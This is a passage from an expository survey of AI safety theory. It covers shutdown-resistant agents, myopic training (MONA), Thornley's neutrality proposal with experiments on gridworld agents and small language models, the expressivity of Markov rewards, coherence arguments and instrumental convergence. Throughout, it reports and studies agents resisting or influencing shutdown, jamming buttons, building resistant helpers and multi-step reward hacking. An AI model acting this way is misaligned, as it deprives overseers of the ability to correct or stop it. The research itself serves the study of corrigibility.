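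Like the ignorant agent, this agent fails to include the change of goal in its forecast, but here the error makes it accept correction. Its sums come out the same as the indifferent agent's, but for a different reason. The indifferent agent can predict a button press and expects compensation for it.

To show that the agent has no reason to interfere, Everitt and colleagues use diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Changing something can be a means to reward only if a path of arrows leads from one of the agent's actions, through that thing, to a reward. For an agent that ignores changes to its reward function, no such path runs through the later reward function, because that function affects neither the rewards the agent counts nor the actions it plans. This holds however capable the agent becomes, provided that it plans in this way. The presence of a path, however, doesn't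 prove that the agent has an incentive.

The main objection is that the agent cares as little about accidents as about corrections, like the ignorant robot that damages its own computer by driving into a rock. The people in charge can repair the damage without the agent resisting, but they also have to prevent it, since the agent won't.

Some ordinary training methods ignore interruptions in a similar way. Q-learning values an action by assuming that the best-looking action will follow, even if someone interrupts the agent. In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues trained programs in a gridworld, a small maze of squares, where an interruption could stop them. According to *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024), a program based on Q-learning allowed the interruption, while one called A2C, which learns from the actions it actually takes, learned to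 avoid it. Thornley, Roman and colleagues object that the method doesn't work for A2C's family of algorithms. It also ensures only that training never rewards an agent for avoiding interruption, so the agent might still avoid it in a new situation.

### Shortening the horizon

If the factory agent cares only about today's clips, it gets 10 by leaving the button alone and 8 by jamming it. It leaves the button alone because pressing the button would take away nothing it values. Nobody has to compensate it or restrict its forecasts.

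But it also won't make the tool that brings 6 clips today and 15 tomorrow. A longer horizon lets the agent do more useful work but also gives it more reason to keep running. David Dalrymple suggested in 2022 that an agent's utility function could cover a limited period, after which the agent would prefer to shut down. Thornley and colleagues reply that there may be no period long enough for the agent to be capable and short enough for it to be safe.

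*MONA* (2025), whose name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, keeps the agent's own horizon short and gets the foresight from an overseer. Training rewards each action with

r^I + r^A

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved future prospects. If the overseer thinks the tool will add 5 clips tomorrow, making it scores 6 + 5 = 11, against 10 for normal work. Jamming scores 8 unless the overseer approves of it. The agent may in fact make 10 more clips tomorrow because it jammed the button, but those clips never count towards the reward for jamming.

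This aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action that looks harmless sets up an undeserved reward later. The agent can still learn to cheat within a single step, for instance by making a useless tool look impressive, but *MONA* treats this as the easier problem. Its experiments used language models in two-step tasks and simpler agents in longer gridworld tasks.

The agent is only as far-sighted as the overseer. If a tool would really add 8 clips but looks worthless to the overseer, it scores 6 and the agent doesn't make it. A designer can shift some of the foresight back to the agent, which recovers some of these plans but also brings back some of the incentive to jam the button. Overvaluing an action is dangerous too. An overseer who thought jamming was worth 3 clips would raise the score for jamming to 11. The method controls only what its own training rewards, so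 a language model might still have long-term aims it picked up earlier.

### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an agent that can care about the distant future but not about how long the agent itself runs. He calls a history that ends in shutdown a trajectory. The agent may prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Preference here describes only behaviour, so an agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

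In the factory, the agent prefers 10 clips to 8 in one day, and 20 clips to 18 in two days. It chooses at random between 10 clips in one day and 20 in two, and would still do so if the two-day option produced 1,000 clips. Under utility indifference, by contrast, one extra clip would break a tie between two histories. The factory agent's preferences are incomplete, so no single utility function can represent them.

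An agent that resisted shutdown at random would hardly be safe. But outside a laboratory, an action rarely settles how long an agent will run. Suppose the factory agent has a 50 per cent chance of running for a second day if it leaves the button alone and a 99 per cent chance if it jams it:

| | Clips if it runs one day | Clips if it runs two days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 20 | 15 |
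| Jam the button | 8 | 18 | 17.9 |

An agent that maximises the average jams the shutdown button. Thornley's agent leaves the button alone because it compares the options at each length and ignores how likely each length is. He calls this condition Neutrality: roughly, the agent never gives anything up to shift probability from one length to another.

Thornley has proved that Neutrality follows from his condition on trajectories and some other conditions. One of these is that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to change how likely each one is. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that violates this to someone who chooses to settle a question by tossing a coin and then pays to bias the coin. Neutrality prevents resistance only when resisting leaves the agent worse off at one or more trajectory lengths and better off at none. If the agent could make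 an extra clip from the parts of the button, for example, Neutrality wouldn't stop it from taking the button apart.

The agent still has a reason to avoid accidents that don't shut it down. A broken arm would reduce the number of clips whether the agent ran for one day or two.

### Training an agent to choose lengths at random

To produce these preferences, Thornley and colleagues put an agent through the same gridworld many times and reduce its reward when it repeats a length. The agent collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. In run i, a coin of value c brings a reward of

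λ^(N − (i−1)/k) · c/m

N is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect at the chosen length. λ is set to 0.9.

Suppose there are two runs and two lengths, and the agent always collects everything available at the length it chooses. The first run brings a reward of 1. The second brings 0.9^(1/2), or about 0.95, if the agent repeats the length, and about 1.05 if it changes. The agent would do best to alternate, but it can't tell which run it is in. If it chooses the longer length with probability p each time, the chance of a repeat is p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest when p is 1/2. Dividing by m stops the length with more coins from bringing more reward. The paper proves that, for any series of two or more runs, every policy with the highest expected reward chooses all lengths equally often and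 collects as much as possible at each.

Their experiments measure USEFULNESS, the share of the available coins an agent collects given the length it has chosen, and NEUTRALITY, how evenly it chooses between lengths. NEUTRALITY ranges from 0 to 1 when there are two lengths. In their main gridworld, agents with ordinary rewards averaged 0.94 for USEFULNESS and 0.20 for NEUTRALITY, and agents with the new rewards averaged 0.90 and 0.99. These agents stored their policies in a table and learned one maze at a time. When the researchers stopped dividing by m, NEUTRALITY stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other, so the method doesn't need an exact value for m.

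In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) moved on to neural networks and to mazes that the agents had not seen in training. They used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C. NEUTRALITY was 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C, and USEFULNESS was 0.74 with both. USEFULNESS was 11 per cent higher with PPO and 18 per cent higher with A2C than for agents trained with ordinary rewards, although those agents did better in the mazes they had trained on. The researchers suggest that choosing at random keeps an agent from fitting its training mazes too closely.

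They also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written choices between short and long trajectories. One test used new prompts with the same kind of choice. In another, the model could accept a lower score at each trajectory length to make a later shutdown more likely, which always raised the expected score.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
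|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a longer trajectory | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The training never included prompts with uncertain shutdown, so the change in the second and third rows supports Thornley's argument that one pattern leads to the other. But "never pays" would mean a probability of 0, and both models remain well above that. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so was better at every length, so it may have learned to avoid the subject rather than to ignore the probabilities. In an earlier experiment, the smaller Llama-3.2-3B influenced a human overseer 91 per cent of the time before training and 47 per cent after. All these models were answering questions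 about shutdown, and none could resist it.

It is unclear whether the method would work on a more capable agent with bad goals. Training such an agent to be neutral might be as hard as giving it good goals. Cullen and colleagues expect it to be easier, because anyone can observe how long an agent ran and the pattern is simple enough to carry over to new situations. They plan to test this.

Successors are a problem for Thornley's agent too. It builds a helper that resists shutdown if the helper would let the factory make 13 clips in one day or 26 in two. In a comment under *Towards shutdownable agents*, one of the researchers admits that the agent's preferences don't guarantee against this. The researcher adds that the easiest helper for an agent to make would be a copy of itself, which would also be neutral, and that the agent wouldn't go to any trouble to hide the helpers it builds, so people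 would probably notice them.

### The cost in usefulness

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that it is often good for an agent to run for longer. In one of his gridworlds, an agent has two steps but can press a button to get three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. A neutral agent presses it half the time and otherwise collects only one coin. It would still press the button only half the time if the extra steps gave access to a thousand coins. Yet it gets the maximum score for USEFULNESS, because the metric compares it only with agents that run for the same length of time. Thorstad likens this to refusing to pay tax on the grounds that, whether or not you go to jail, you will have more money if you haven't paid.

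Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley has argued that neutral agents can also be useful in that sense, since real choices are between options of uncertain length and the agent need not choose at random between those. But an agent that ignores the chance of shutdown can still waste opportunities. Suppose the factory agent can rush its work and make 11 clips in one day or 21 in two, but rushing makes the programmers 99 per cent likely to shut it down after the first day. Rushing makes more clips at each length, so the agent rushes and makes 11.1 clips on average instead of 15. The programmers can then shut it down without resistance and train it not to rush, but this doesn't recover the lost clips.

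Thorstad accepts that some safety measures are worth a loss of performance, but he doubts that anyone has shown this one to be necessary. An agent that cares what people want should treat an urgent request to stop as evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and may then prefer to stop even without a special objective. This depends on the agent knowing roughly what people want. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that tries to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction and learns that drugs are the best way to do it. It can see from its programmers' alarm that they are dissatisfied, but it still expects more satisfaction from drugging people than from stopping, so it resists. Thorstad replies that an agent may fail to do everything people want and still care enough about their wishes not to cause a catastrophe after a clear warning.

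## From 2018: what rewards summed over time can express

Most of the artificial agents described so far add up a reward for each step. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton suggested that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives at each step. Researchers call this the reward hypothesis. If it is true, a designer can replace a ranking of whole histories with a reward function and a discount factor without losing anything.

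### A walk along a cliff

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives an example that doesn't fit. Someone will walk along a cliff for ever, where there are three parallel paths. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The walker can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up, so some routes combine paths.

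Nothing here looks irrational. Suppose, though, that the reward depends only on which path the walker is on and whether she stays or jumps, and that the discount factor is always 0.9. The argument also requires utilities for the mixed routes, and the following values give the totals that Pitis reports. From the middle path, jumping at once is worth 80, and waiting one step first is worth 70. From the high path, going down as fast as possible is worth 70, and waiting one step first is worth 60.

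The reward for staying on the middle path for one step must then be 70 − 0.9 · 80 = −2, so staying there forever is worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. On the high path the reward is 60 − 0.9 · 70 = −3, and staying forever is worth −30. The sum therefore ranks the high path below the middle one, although the walker prefers the high path by 50 to 0. Changing the discount factor doesn't help, because with these numbers the middle path is worth exactly 10 more for every γ below 1.

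Pitis then asked what rationality does require. He considered prospects, each consisting of a starting state and a policy to follow from there, and assumed that the agent ranks them in the same way whatever the date and whatever happened before. Four of his seven axioms are versions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The other three are:

- If two policies would produce the same course of events from some state, the agent is indifferent between them there.
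- The agent ranks plans for what to do after an action in the same way before and after it takes that action.
- Following a policy for n steps and then switching to another comes as close as you like in value to following the first for ever, if n is large enough.

These axioms lead to a recursion for the value of taking action a in state s and then following policy Π:

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s', Π)]

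Here s' is the next state. The formula follows mainly from the second of the three axioms, that the agent ranks later plans identically before and after acting. Its utility functions before and after then represent the same ranking, so they can differ only in zero point and scale. The shift in the zero point is the reward R, and the change of scale is the discount Γ, which can differ between actions. In the cliff example, we can reproduce all the utilities above with a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875 for staying on the middle path, and a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5 for staying on the high path.

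The factor can be greater than 1 for some actions, as long as value shrinks in the long run. Earlier economists had excluded this because repeating such an action forever would make values grow without limit. Pitis replies that the repetition may be impossible. For example, a chess player can't keep repeating the same opening move, so we don't need to rank a game in which she does.

A constant discount factor can still lead to the right behaviour. For any γ below 1, Pitis shows how to construct rewards that preserve the best policy and its value. The rewards of −2 and −3 come from this construction, and an agent that follows them correctly jumps down to the low path. Only the ranking of worse policies is wrong. If the agent couldn't jump and had to choose between the high and middle paths, it would wrongly choose the middle one. This could matter a good deal, since Pitis thinks general goals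 may be so complicated that no real agent ever finds the best policy.

### Tasks that no reward captures

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether a designer can always express a task with a Markov reward, one that depends on the present state and action but not on anything earlier. The task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. The rankings can leave some pairs unranked. For each kind of task, they found examples that no Markov reward captures.

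One task that such rewards cannot express is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever that is. If the rewards make going north as good as going east in every square, they make a zigzag just as good.

The proof uses a smaller case, which works for all three kinds of task. Suppose a robot visits two rooms in turn and plays jazz or blues in each, and its owner wants the music in the two rooms to differ. Let j1 and b1 be the rewards for jazz and blues in the first room, and j2 and b2 the rewards in the second, after any discounting. The histories the owner likes are worth j1 + b2 and b1 + j2, and the ones she dislikes are worth j1 + j2 and b1 + b2. Each pair has the same total, so the two good histories can't both be worth more than the two bad ones.

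Two comparisons are enough to give a ranking of policies that no Markov reward can express. If blues should be better in the second room after jazz in the first, the reward for blues in the second room (b2) must be greater than the reward for jazz there (j2). If jazz should be better after blues, j2 must be greater than b2. A Markov reward also can't express a task in which the acceptable policies are the two mixed ones, jazz then blues and blues then jazz. It can make jazz then blues the only best policy by giving a point for jazz in the first room and a point for blues in the second, but any rewards that make both mixed policies best also make the other two best.

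The owner's taste violates separability over time, which Koopmans had to assume for his discounted sum. She could avoid the problem by including what the robot last played in its state, so that the reward could depend on it.

Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. For a given environment, an efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward or determine that there isn't one. But a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments and no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer may need to know where the agent will operate.

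### The missing axiom

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They started with preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories. If these preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function u over histories, and a reward always exists trivially, because the agent can be given the change in u at each step. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but calculating them may require remembering all of it.

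A Markov reward requires one more axiom, about putting the same step t in front of two different histories, A and B. The step must multiply the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which depends only on t. Bowling and colleagues express this without using numbers for value, as indifference between two lotteries:

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

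If γ(t) is 1, each lottery is a fair coin toss, and the agent doesn't mind which of the two histories the extra step delays. If γ(t) is 0.5, the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 4, and t brings a reward of 1. Then t followed by A is worth 1 + 5 = 6, and t followed by B is worth 1 + 2 = 3. The first lottery is worth (2/3) · 6 + (1/3) · 4 and the second (2/3) · 3 + (1/3) · 10, and both come to about 5.33.

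Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some reward function r and discount γ(t), between 0 and 1, represent them in this way:

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

This has the same form as the recursion for the cliff, except that its factors never exceed 1. A constant γ(t) below 1 gives geometric discounting, and a constant of 1 gives a plain sum.

The robot owner's preferences violate the new axiom. Jazz in the first room makes blues the better choice in the second, and blues in the first makes jazz better. A factor γ(t) can shrink the difference between two histories but can't reverse it.

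Some goals violate the older axioms instead. Suppose a taxi firm wants to earn as much as it can while keeping average emissions at or below 10. Plan A earns 5 and emits 10, plan B earns 8 and emits 14, and plan C earns 1 and emits 4. The firm prefers A to B because B is over the limit. But a coin toss between B and C emits 9 and earns 4.5 on average, while a toss between A and C earns only 3 on average. The firm therefore prefers the toss that includes B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that such limits do not fit their definition of a goal. One could equally conclude that their definition is too narrow, since limits on average risk or pollution are common and useful.

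*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject goals that violate completeness by involving options the agent can't compare. This excludes Thornley's neutral agent, which has no preference between running for one day and running for two.

A designer can also keep several rewards separate. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that this is enough to pick out any set of deterministic policies, which never choose at random. In the two-room example, the owner could count jazz and blues separately and require at least one of each. Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra freedom requires giving up at least one axiom.

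### Combining values that discount at different rates

An agent's total value may not be a geometrically discounted sum, even if each of the values that make it up is. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, illustrate this with a couple who make decisions by adding up their utilities. Constantine's daily discount factor is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8. They can have 10 units of enjoyment each today or 15 each tomorrow. Their combined utility is 10 + 10 = 20 for today's option and 7.5 + 12 = 19.5 for tomorrow's, so they take the 10.

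If both options are delayed by a day, the 10 units count as 5 + 8 = 13 and the 15 units as 3.75 + 9.6 = 13.35. The couple plan to wait for the 15, but when the day comes they change their minds and take the 10. Neither would change their mind alone, since Constantine always prefers the 10 and Patience always prefers the 15. Together they seem more patient about distant choices because Constantine's weights shrink faster, so Patience's preference has more influence on the total.

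Jackson and Yariv proved that the problem extends beyond adding up utilities. If people's discount factors differ, any collective utility function that respects their unanimous preferences is either time-inconsistent or follows one person. According to the published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), non-dictatorial voting methods lead to intransitive decisions, so that plan A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. In laboratory experiments, Jackson and Yariv had people choose on behalf of others with different discount factors. Three quarters of the choosers showed present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent. Jackson and Yariv suggest that a single person's present bias may come from competing motives in the same way.

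The theorem assumes that the group gives its members the same weights whenever it decides, which is a form of Halevy's time invariance. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, showed that a group can be time-consistent if it instead multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor every day. On the second day, Constantine has a weight of 0.5 and Patience has a weight of 0.8. The 10 units count as 13 and the 15 units as 13.35, exactly as planned, so the couple wait.

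To defend such weights, Millner and Heal imagine a planner who divides an inheritance equally between 60-year-old twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha. Ten years later, Ada has spent much more of her share than Bertha. A planner who still gave the sisters equal weight would want to take money from Bertha and give it to Ada, whereas one whose weights had changed in line with the sisters' discount factors would leave the money where it is.

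Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, found the same conflict within a single artificial agent. Each day the agent either plays, which brings a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, or works, which brings 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two values gives:

| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
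| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start working tomorrow. The next day it faces the same table, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis showed that this is hard to avoid. He assumed that each value and the agent as a whole satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and are time-consistent, and that the agent is indifferent between two plans whenever all its values are. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's utility is a weighted sum of its values. If two plans starting tomorrow are equally good for play but not for work, the difference between them as seen today is 0.9 times as large as it will be tomorrow, so the agent as a whole must have a discount factor of 0.9. If the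 plans differ only in play, the same reasoning gives 0.5. The agent can't have both factors, unless one of the values has no weight.

The solution, as in Millner and Heal, is to let the weights depend on the past by multiplying each value's weight by its own discount factor at every step. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 · 3 = 2.7, and playing once more before working is worth 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.9 · 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. The weight of work relative to play grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 at each step, so after five steps it is about 19 times what it was at the start.

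This agrees with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, since each day's weights for later rewards are the first day's weights rescaled. The agent also needs a memory, because its reward for playing differs between the first day and the fifth even though its surroundings are the same. Pitis's remedy is to store one running number for each value and treat those numbers as part of the state.

Under this remedy, the agent's first-day preferences determine all its later choices. Play soon comes to count for almost nothing, even if the agent would like to play on day 50. Pitis doubts that later selves should be bound in this way and proposes a compromise called historical discounting. At each step, the new weights are a mixture of the updated old weights, with share η, and the weights the agent would choose if it were starting now, with share 1 − η. The agent keeps to its first-day preferences if η is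 1 and chooses afresh each day if η is 0.

In his example, the agent gradually comes to value playing once every ten steps instead of all the time. With η at 0, it plays for five steps before settling into that pattern, and the result is worth 2.635 by the first day's standard. With η at 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every ten. This is worth 3.105, about 3 per cent below the maximum of 3.2. The later selves get the pattern they want, and the first gives up very little because it hardly cares about the distant future. However, the agent is then no longer quite time-consistent.

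### Utility functions that fit any behaviour

While a sum of Markov rewards can't express some reasonable goals, a utility function over whole histories can fit any behaviour at all. Everitt and colleagues' way of turning a policy into a utility function works for any policy π, however odd:

U(h) = sum over steps k of [1 if the action at step k is the one π selects, otherwise 0]

Over 100 steps, an agent that follows π scores 100, and one that ever departs from it scores less. The policy could be to twitch for ever, and the twitching agent would still be maximising utility. (For an endless history, the scores need discounting.)

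If π depends only on the present state, these scores are even a Markov reward. This doesn't contradict Abel and colleagues, whose more interesting examples involve several policies at once. An observer sees an agent follow a single policy, and some reward function will always fit that policy.

This is a problem for coherence arguments, which are supposed to show that capable agents will behave like expected utility maximisers. The usual argument is that an agent with incoherent preferences will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off, like the woman who lost 30 cents by trading pies in a circle. Capable agents would learn to avoid such losses, so one can treat them as maximisers and predict, for example, that they will protect their goals.

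Rohin Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that the conclusion doesn't follow. If utility can depend on the whole history, it can give the woman a point for each trade she makes. She then gets the highest possible score, and the 30 cents are no loss by her standards. Likewise, an agent that lets anyone rewrite its goals maximises its utility if it gets a point each time it agrees. So we can't tell whether an agent will protect its goals just from knowing that it maximises some utility function.

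Thornley made a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem describes agents that satisfy its axioms, but it doesn't prove that an agent that violates them will suffer a loss. The clearest case is an agent that violates completeness. Suppose it has no preference between a holiday in Cardiff and one in Bangkok, whether or not Cardiff is discounted by £5. It could swap a discounted holiday in Cardiff for Bangkok, and then Bangkok for Cardiff at full price. But it can avoid this loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down.

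The rule works, but it requires the agent to remember what it has turned down. It also makes the agent act more like one with complete preferences over time. Once it has given up the discounted holiday, it will refuse to swap Bangkok for Cardiff at full price, just as if it preferred Bangkok.

One reply to Shah is that a utility function is informative only if it is much simpler than the behaviour it explains. Suppose a robot passes through 1,000 rooms and chooses one of two doors in each. If its choices follow no pattern, a function that gives it a point for each choice it made has to list all 1,000 and doesn't help predict the next one. If it always takes the door nearer the exit, a function that rewards getting out quickly explains every choice and predicts the next one.

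Another reply is to restrict what the utility function can depend on. If the woman cares only about which pie she has and how much money is left, her three trades are a real loss, and no utility function of those two things fits them. Engineers who train an agent to earn money or win games may have good reason to impose a similar restriction.

Both replies make prediction possible again, but by adding assumptions that the coherence arguments don't provide. The first doesn't favour goal preservation as such, because "accept any change the owner asks for" is at least as short a description as "make as many clips as possible". The second needs evidence about what a particular agent cares about.

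## From 2020: the dispute over whether rational agents preserve their goals

Coherence arguments alone don't show that an agent will protect its goals. Omohundro and Bostrom argued for this more directly, by listing goal preservation, survival, self-improvement and acquiring resources as means that help with almost any end. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that a wide range of agents will pursue such means. He combined it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

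Most of the criticism discussed here concerns how often keeping a goal benefits an agent. A 2025 paper goes further and argues that an agent is not irrational if it drops a goal, even when keeping the goal would benefit it.

### When changing a goal serves it

James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström argued in 2020 that an artificial agent might change its utility function so that it could cooperate, bargain, make promises and threats, or resist blackmail. Resisting blackmail works much like the earlier case of the agent that deterred a thief by adding a desire for revenge. If an agent gives itself a strong dislike of paying blackmailers and they can see this, they have no reason to threaten it.

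This works only if others can observe the agent's goals and respond to them, which is why Everitt and colleagues describe such exceptions as mainly game-theoretic. It can also fail if everyone does it. For example, if two agents have 10 clips to divide and each makes itself unwilling to accept fewer than 7, they can't agree on any division. Miller and colleagues suggested that agents in very competitive environments might end up with nearly the same utility function, chosen for its effect on others. That would contradict a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which requires intelligence and goals to be independent.

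Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* gives an example without a second agent. Sia, an imaginary superintelligence, repeatedly chooses between two buttons, and at first she wants only to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing either button makes her want only to press the other. If she does what she wants at each step, she alternates and presses the left button half the time. If she presses the right button every time, she keeps her goal of pressing the left one but never achieves it.

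Like the exceptions that Omohundro and Bostrom allowed, these agents still judge the change by their present values.

### Desires drawn at random

Such cases might be rare. To find out what to expect in general, Gallow supposes that we know nothing about Sia's desires and treats them as a random draw from all possible desires. Each possible set of desires assigns a number to every way the world might turn out. Gallow then asks, for a particular decision, how likely the drawn desires are to favour each option.

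For any two options with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. That is also true of the choice between keeping one's desires and changing them. This argument doesn't refute Bostrom, who claimed only that most agents would protect their goals.

Gallow finds that random desires make Sia more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, or give her more choices later. He finds no such bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources.

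The first bias arises because a gamble's expected utility is an average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. Suppose Sia can bring about any one of three outcomes for certain, or take a gamble that might produce any of them. If she cares only about which outcome occurs, the gamble can't be better than choosing the best of the three for certain.

A simplified case, which is not Gallow's own model, shows how a change of desires can be a gamble of this kind. If Sia keeps her desires, she will later choose between outcomes A and B. If she changes them, she will choose between C and D, and her new desires are equally likely to favour either. Her present utilities for the four outcomes are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Keeping her desires gets her the better of A and B, which is worth 2/3 on average. Changing them gets her C or D at random, which is worth 1/2 on average. Keeping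 them has the higher expected utility with probability 17/24, or about 71 per cent. In the remaining cases, the average of her utilities for C and D is higher than her utility for the better of A and B.

This is a tendency with many exceptions, and it doesn't account for what an agent gives up to protect its desires. Gallow points out that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he isn't likely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Likewise, if Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to protect her desires from tampering would delay the delivery.

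It is also doubtful how much we can learn about an actual agent by considering random desires. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises an argument about shutdown by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which swaps an agent's values among the possible outcomes. We can learn little about what the agent will do from what most of the swapped versions would favour, since it acts on its own values. Gallow's method faces a similar difficulty, because training doesn't pick desires at random. He assumes random desires only for the sake of argument, and thinks it is fair to object that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do it.

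The calculation also uses the desires Sia has before the change to score C and D. If she scored them by her new desires, she would expect to get the better of C and D, just as she expects to get the better of A and B if she changes nothing, and the bias would disappear. Gallow's result therefore can't show that a rational agent has to judge its future by its present desires.

### What it means to promote a goal

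In 2024 another philosopher questioned the idea that some means promote almost every goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, starts from the common view that you have an instrumental reason to do something if and only if it promotes one of your goals. If you want to stay dry, you have a reason to put up your umbrella, unless it is full of holes. Bostrom's argument about resources then has two premises:

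1. An agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources if and only if doing so promotes one of its goals.
2. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal.

It follows that almost any agent has such a reason. But whether the second premise is true depends on what "promote" means. On probabilistic accounts, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than it would otherwise be. On fit-based accounts, the action has to suit the goal in some way. Sharadin argues that both accounts undermine the second premise.

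His example is resources, so the conclusion doesn't automatically extend to goals. On a probabilistic account, keeping a goal often does promote it. Suppose Marian wants a certain wall to be blue and needs two days to paint it. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day, and she knows that if she loses it, the wall will never be blue. If pressing the button raises the chance of a blue wall from 0 to 90 per cent, it promotes her goal.

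But having a reason to press it doesn't mean she would be irrational not to. You may have a reason to take an umbrella and a better reason to leave it at home.

Sharadin also points out that philosophers have long looked for reasons that everyone has, whatever their goals. Christine Korsgaard, for instance, argued that every rational agent has a reason to value its own capacity to have goals. But Marian would still have that capacity if she stopped caring about the wall and took up the cello.

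### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) ask whether rationality requires Marian to press the button. They accept that keeping a goal is usually rational and usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. They deny only that dropping the goal is irrational.

They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Means-rationality matches the definition of instrumental rationality in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013). As an example of ends-rationality, someone might want her values to be consistent for its own sake, then conclude that consistency doesn't matter in itself and drop the goal.

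Defenders of instrumental convergence can't rely on ends-rationality. Their thesis should hold for an agent with any final goal, however pointless, and an agent that reasoned about its ends might well decide to give its goal up. They therefore have to show that dropping a goal violates means-rationality, and Southan and colleagues argue that it doesn't:

1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
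2. While Marian has her goal, she can do everything it requires, such as painting the first half of the wall.
3. Once she has lost the goal, it is no longer hers, so means-rationality doesn't require her to paint the second half.
4. So at no time does she fail to take a required means to a goal she has.

The obvious objection is to the second step, because keeping the goal seems to be one of the things it requires. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it would normally be irrational for Marian to make sure she lacks something she will need, for instance by throwing away her only brush, but they make an exception for the goal itself. Without the brush, she would still want a blue wall tomorrow and be unable to paint it, whereas if she drops the goal, she will no longer want a blue wall, so she never fails to achieve a goal while she has it.

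Their "goal-first objection" raises a related question about whether success should be measured by the goal itself or by whether the agent still has it. Marian wants the wall to be blue, and if she loses that goal, the wall won't be blue, whatever she wants by then. Southan replied in an online discussion of the paper that an agent who drops a goal fails when measured by "the goal" but never when measured by "her goal".

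### Marian's mistake

A critic argues that Marian is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one unless she keeps wanting it. The critic also argues that the answer to the delay objection applies the wrong test, because people are means-irrational when they neglect the means to their goals, whether or not they go on to fail.

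Whether Marian achieves her goal doesn't show whether she was rational. If she never buys paint, but a decorator comes to the wrong address and paints her wall blue, she achieves her goal despite having been irrational. If she does everything right but a lorry knocks the wall down, she fails without having been irrational. So even if she never fails to achieve a goal she has, she may still have neglected a necessary means.

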